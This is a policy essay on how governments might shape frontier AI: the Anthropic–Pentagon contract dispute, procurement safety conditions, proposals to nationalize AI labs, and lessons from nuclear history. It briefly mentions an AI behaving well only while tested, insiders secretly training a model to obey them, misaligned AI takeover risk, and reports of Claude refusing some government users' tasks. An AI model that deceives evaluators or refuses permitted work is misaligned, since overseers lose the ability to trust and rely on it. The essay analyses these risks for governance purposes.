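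American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. They barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already running on the Department's systems.

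In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began negotiating over a new military platform, and the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons and that lawmakers had not foreseen how much surveillance AI would make possible.

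On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Department. Hegseth might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to supply what national defense needs. These threats were inconsistent, because the Department would be calling Anthropic too dangerous to use while claiming that national defense needed its model.

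Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

The contract was worth at most an average of $25 million a quarter to Anthropic, about half a percent of its revenue in early 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to the company, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, also work for the military.

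#### Two courts, two answers

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and barred officials from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin agreed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but found no sign that it had considered anything milder than a ban. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official negotiating with Amodei wrote, "I think we are very close here."

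In September, two of the three appeals judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. They concluded that the Department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. They also noted that Claude had sometimes refused tasks from government users, and that a disagreement over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

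The difference is partly due to the wording of the two laws. The law Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and that term hardly describes an American company that insists on the terms of its contract. The other law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

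#### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, defended the Department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The argument has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. But these are reasons for the military to buy from someone else, and they don't explain why a company that makes parts for the Navy shouldn't use Claude for its accounting.

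Unlike most of the reports about investors, the dispute provides evidence of a changed decision. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, before anyone threatened it, and kept the last two despite the threats. Whether keeping them made anyone safer depends on what the Department's other suppliers allow. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of them had ever raised such concerns, and after February they knew they could suffer consequences for doing so.

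The government has also pushed for tighter restrictions. Later in 2026 it had Anthropic temporarily limit access to another model, Fable 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify limiting access. In both cases officials wanted the final decision on how the model could be used, whether or not that meant tighter restrictions.

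### Safety conditions on public money

A government can also require the companies it buys from to test their systems or protect them from theft. American agencies already do this for cloud services, including AI models that run on them, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A provider has to meet a standard set of security requirements, have an independent assessor check that it does, and keep reporting on its security after approval. The requirements are stricter for more sensitive data. Agencies generally can't use a service without approval, and the government can withdraw approval if a provider fails to maintain its security.

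Claude received FedRAMP approval in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and the Department and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before using it. FedRAMP mainly protects the government's data, so a model could pass even if it misled its users or helped them build a weapon. An agency concerned about those dangers would have to add tests for them.

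The law in the appeals case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives officials much more discretion. An agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, normally after giving the supplier a chance to respond. The agency can then bar the supplier from contracts and from subcontracts on the agency's work. Officials could use this power against an AI company that protected its models badly, but the Department used it against one that wouldn't lift its restrictions. A published list of tests would be harder to use against a cautious company.

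Agencies also can't get a company to accept conditions that cost it more than the money is worth. A company with a contract worth $100 million a year might accept $5 million of extra testing, but not a delay that cost it $5 billion. Offering time on government computers gives agencies even less influence over the biggest developers. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion within a year, about 37 times the government's estimated budget for high-capability computing in fiscal year 2025. A safety condition on computing time would mostly affect universities and small companies.

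Early access for government testers would be a useful condition that adds little burden. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. An agency could refuse to buy any model whose developer had skipped this step. If the testers worked while the company did its own final checks, they might not delay the release at all. The public would also benefit wherever companies sell much the same model to everyone.

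Officials who want the newest model quickly would be tempted to waive the condition, just as a company's executives might be tempted to cut testing short. Congress could reduce that temptation by having an agency that doesn't use the models decide on waivers, and by requiring that agency to publish each waiver it grants.

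## Putting frontier AI development under one government project

A government that attaches conditions to its contracts still lets companies decide when to train and release a new model. Some people want the state to make those decisions. They often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Their plans differ widely on who would own the laboratories, who would pay, and what the work would be for.

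### The proposals

The best-known plan comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task.

Despite the name, the commission described a large procurement program. Congress would let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Defense Department would give the program a DX rating, which makes suppliers fill its orders before all others. Several companies could take part at once and would keep their laboratories, so they might go on racing one another with public money. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post pointed out that in the 1940s the government owned the bomb project and firms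 like DuPont worked for it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo moon program as a model because it involved more of society.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed real state ownership, but only if investors give up on the two companies. The research would move to something like a national laboratory that answers to Congress. The computing would run like a water or electric utility, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Staff would earn civil service pay. The laboratory would work on making AI useful to the public and stop pursuing AGI, the goal of the commission's plan.

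Investors had not stopped funding AI companies by late 2026, but if they did, the government would face a large bill. Anthropic's $70 billion of commitments for the next year equal more than a third of what the federal government spends on all research and development. A bankruptcy court could cancel some of those contracts, but the models would still need computers to run on.

A third idea is an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the physics center near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Member governments pay for it roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The publication requirement would suit frontier AI poorly, since a laboratory that published its most capable models would also be giving them to criminals and hostile armies. Member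 countries could also still race each other unless they gave up their own projects.

Governments discussed an arrangement of that kind for nuclear technology in 1946. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. China might say the same of an AI laboratory set up by the United States and its allies.

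Finally, a government can take control gradually without owning anything. It can send inspectors into laboratories, set security rules, restrict who may buy a model, and classify research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how far this could go under the Defense Production Act. The act might also let the president control who gets essential supplies. If the government claimed the computing needed to train frontier models, nobody else could train one, even though no company would have changed owners. Experts disagree about whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

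Politicians have also proposed that the government own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give a public fund half of each leading AI company (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Days later, Trump said the government might take stakes too (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Sam Altman floated a 5 percent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

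| Proposal | Owner | Who pays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's program | Companies | Congress, through contracts | Reach AGI before China |
| Schneier and Sanders | Public bodies | Taxpayers and users | Useful AI for the public |
| International laboratory | Member governments | Member governments | Shared research |
| Control in steps | Companies | Investors and customers | Mainly national security |
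| Senator Sanders's fund | Half public, half private | Existing shareholders give up stock | Share the profits |

Part ownership could make the government less cautious. If the public fund owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that lowered the share price by 2 percent would cost the fund $10 billion. Officials would have a reason to dislike the delay even if they had the votes to order it.

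### How likely a government-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop at which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the odds that a government-led project would develop the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. They were asked to assume that someone in the United States would develop this system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped and could use the finished model as it liked. Strict regulation did not count, nor did a law requiring companies to hand over a copy of the model.

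The average estimate was 34 percent. The participants thought a consortium of laboratories was the most likely form (14 percent), followed by a single contractor (9 percent). They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalizing a company partway through, and 3 percent to legally compelling a company to do the work. If a government-led project succeeded, they estimated a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it.

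The 34 percent applies only if such a system appears in the United States by 2035. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of that should put the overall chance of a successful government-led project at

0.7 × 0.34 ≈ 24 percent

The participants were also very unsure. On average, they were 90 percent confident that a perfectly informed forecaster's answer would lie between 11 and 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent, and three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

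Historical precedents gave the participants little guidance. The organizers had collected 35 American innovations, and the government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the important past AI systems. Giving five such categories equal weight produced an estimate of 59 percent, well above what the participants believed. Some participants expected fear of China to push the government into acting. But AI might advance too quickly for the government to react, and a system that speeds up research may not attract attention the way an explosion does.

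### Effects on safety

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar compared a single project with several and concluded, very tentatively, that a single one would probably do more harm than good.

#### Racing between companies

A single project could delay a model without losing customers to a domestic rival, which is the simplest safety argument for merging the companies.

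Teams inside the project could still compete, however, and competition between companies has some benefits. Companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They also make safer products when customers can tell the difference. Customer pressure probably does more to prevent bad advice from a chatbot than to prevent a model from hiding its aims, because few customers could detect hidden aims. A government powerful enough to merge the companies could instead order all of them to wait, which would remove much of the same pressure.

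#### Racing with China

Davidson and Hadshar point out that faster American progress could make AI safer, because a country with a long lead has time to stop and test its systems. Merging the American companies would pool their chips and might lengthen the lead, but it might also prompt China to merge its own companies.

Suppose the United States is L months ahead, and a merger multiplies its speed by g for T months while China's speed is multiplied by c. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the lead becomes

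L + (g − c)T

If the United States starts 4 months ahead of China and an American project works 25 percent faster for two years, the lead grows to 10 months if China doesn't react. The lead stays at 4 months if China also speeds up by 25 percent. If China speeds up by 50 percent, the United States ends up 2 months behind.

The project would also have to use its lead for safety, but stopping might be politically hard if Congress had funded it to beat China. A merger could lead China to try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

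#### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help.

One project would give thieves fewer targets. If each of four companies has a 30 percent chance of losing its best model, the chance that at least one does is

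1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent

A single project would do better than several companies even if it had a 50 percent chance of losing its model. But this comparison overstates its advantage, because a thief who breaks into the weakest company may get only the fourth-best model. A single project would also attract more determined attacks, and the government could help protect several companies instead of merging them. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to keep trying.

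Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied this history, concluded that rivals would stay close behind even a project with security as good as at Los Alamos, so nobody should put off safety research in the hope of doing it during a long lead at the end.

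#### Concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would control the most capable AI with no Western competitor, and would have less reason to sell access to everyone else. People inside it could secretly train a model to obey them, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take over the government.

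Supporters of nationalization answer that power is already too concentrated. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction to oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters can at least remove a president, but a government project would give advanced AI to people who already command the army and the police. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands and go to court, while employees of a government laboratory could do little but resign.

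A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and Congress could bar the project from lobbying or buying advertisements. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last once the project was powerful enough to ignore them.

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10 percent chance of taking over. If a merger cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but made a seizure of power by people 3 percentage points more likely, then starting from a 10 percent takeover risk, it would remove 2 points of risk and add 3. Someone who put the takeover risk at 40 percent should favor the merger, because it would remove 8 points and add 3. But Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of AI takeover much, and if they are right, the initial estimate matters far less.

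#### Outside scrutiny

Companies keep secrets too, but a government can make it a crime to reveal its secrets. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He learned that the plant was part of the Manhattan Project only when he became president in 1945. That July, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition raising moral objections to using the atomic bomb on Japan, but it never reached him. An opinion article in Common Dreams argued more broadly that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

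Secrecy also caused ordinary safety problems. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them what the material was for. The physicist Richard Feynman, sent from Los Alamos to advise them, insisted that they couldn't run the plant safely without knowing.

Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to make AI more open. That is plausible under their plan, which does not aim to beat a rival, but much less plausible under the commission's, because a government racing China would want to classify its best work.

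#### Bureaucracy

The need for approvals would probably make a government project slower, which would give safety researchers more time as long as nobody else caught up. But the approvals could also delay a safety team that needed computing time or wanted to shut down a faulty model. Civil service pay would drive away some staff, as Schneier and Sanders accept, and the people who left would include safety researchers.

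### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features that could make a centralized project less dangerous.

Several proposals deal with getting bad news to people who can act on it. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings would go through a special channel like CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time an urgent report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

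The project would also set levels of risk at which work must stop, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Each new training run would need approval from a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.

One office would track foreign AI projects and plan for crises such as a theft of model weights. Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into chips. The project would also have a plan for AI systems to do research themselves, with limits on what they may do without human approval.

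Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to keep the option of giving up on AGI if they can't build it safely. The board would be the main protection for that option, and it would work only if the president couldn't easily replace its members. All members of the National Science Board lost their seats in April 2026, so a law that only creates a board may not be enough.

### Can officials recognize a real solution?

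Even an independent board might approve something dangerous because it couldn't recognize the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, made this argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*.

Soares asks what would happen if the world halted AI progress and officials had to decide which teams could continue. If AI were a mature science, several teams would have detailed theories of how AI systems think and would have shown they could predict strange failures. Officials could then listen to the scientists' consensus, as they do in other fields. Soares thinks even that would be difficult, but perhaps possible.

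Today, officials would hear a jumble of claims instead. One team would say that its model rarely uses offensive language, another that tests show its model can't yet deceive people, and a third that it will have AI systems watch one another. Soares expects officials to fail to choose well among them, for three reasons. The correct answer may be that nobody understands the systems well enough to continue, and no team that wants a license will propose that. The people who most want to go ahead have money and status. And officials will find it hard to keep refusing everyone when they can't say what is missing.

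Soares adds that research on controlling AI usually also makes it more capable, and that a safety theory has to work on the first attempt that matters. Giving someone mock power over a town, while the townspeople can still take it back, doesn't show what that person would do with a real army. Soares therefore wants to stop the development of more capable AI entirely, not just pause it for more research.

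Nuclear history gives this argument some support. Before the first bomb test, physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and their colleagues could check the calculation because the physics was well understood. Even so, a hydrogen bomb that American scientists tested in 1954 exploded with two and a half times the expected force because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. AI safety researchers have nothing as reliable as the physics those scientists used.

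One reply is that officials don't always need a theory. They approve drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials show whether patients get better. The same approach works for AI failures that show up in tests, but an AI, unlike a drug, could behave well only while it is being tested. A reader of Soares's essay raised a different objection, that the Wright brothers worked out how to steer an aircraft only after building gliders good enough to practice on. Safety researchers may likewise need capable models to study, though an accident with one could endanger everyone, unlike a glider crash.

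#### Investors and boards

Soares's argument applies at least as strongly to the people who make these decisions now. Most investors see a company's revenue but never its safety evidence. Directors can question the staff, which gives them some advantage over an outside official, but few could tell a sound alignment theory from a plausible but mistaken one.

The number of people who can say yes matters too. Suppose a convincing but false safety plan fools any decision-maker 30 percent of the time, and five companies each bring one such plan to their own board. If the boards judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

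1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

An official who judged the same five plans one after another would do no better than the boards. A single project helps only if it leads to fewer risky plans or if the official is harder to fool than the boards.

The Ingres database survived because its developers could ask several funders for support. In research funding, a wrong rejection only means a missed opportunity. But if one wrong approval could harm everyone, it is dangerous to let a developer who has been rejected try another reviewer. This is a reason for a government to require every company to pass the same test, which it can do without owning any of them.

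### The Manhattan Project's slow start

People who call for a Manhattan Project are usually thinking of its speed after the Army took over. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee under the head of the National Bureau of Standards, and its first grant for experiments was $6,000. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their report to the committee's chairman, who locked it in a safe. Vannevar Bush then won Roosevelt's support for a full effort. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, 37 months after the letter, and the project tested a bomb 34 months later.

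Nobody else in America was building a bomb during those 37 months, so the government lost only time by waiting. AI companies will keep working while the government decides. If it waited three years and then acted in a hurry, it would take over systems that were already very capable before it had hired a board of experts or agreed on when to stop.

The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds once this was clear. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so the case isn't a pure test, but it suggests that a project to beat China to AGI might not slow down if China fell far behind.

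### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the war, Congress gave the nuclear program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law let companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to be confident in an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission didn't publish their report and issued a construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. In the early 1970s small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent meltdowns. At long public hearings, some of the commission's own experts said that its rules were too weak. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a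 separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Separation did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and critics blame the new regulator's caution for the small number of reactors built since. But the government's weapons plants remained largely self-regulating for decades. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes. Cleaning up another, Hanford in Washington State, will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. American commercial reactors have left nothing as bad, although the country still has no permanent place for their used fuel. The weapons plants did different work, which limits the comparison. Much of Hanford's waste also dates from years when the government cared most about making plutonium quickly, but a project racing for AGI would be under similar pressure.

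The Navy's record is much better. It has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident that harmed the public, and for about three decades Admiral Hyman Rickover both developed its reactors and enforced their safety. Rickover held posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time, which made it hard for either to overrule him, and Navy crews lived close to the reactors they operated. The head of safety at an AI project could hold a similar double appointment. But Rickover knew what a safe reactor looked like and could reject an unsafe one, while a head of AI safety would still face the problem that Soares describes.
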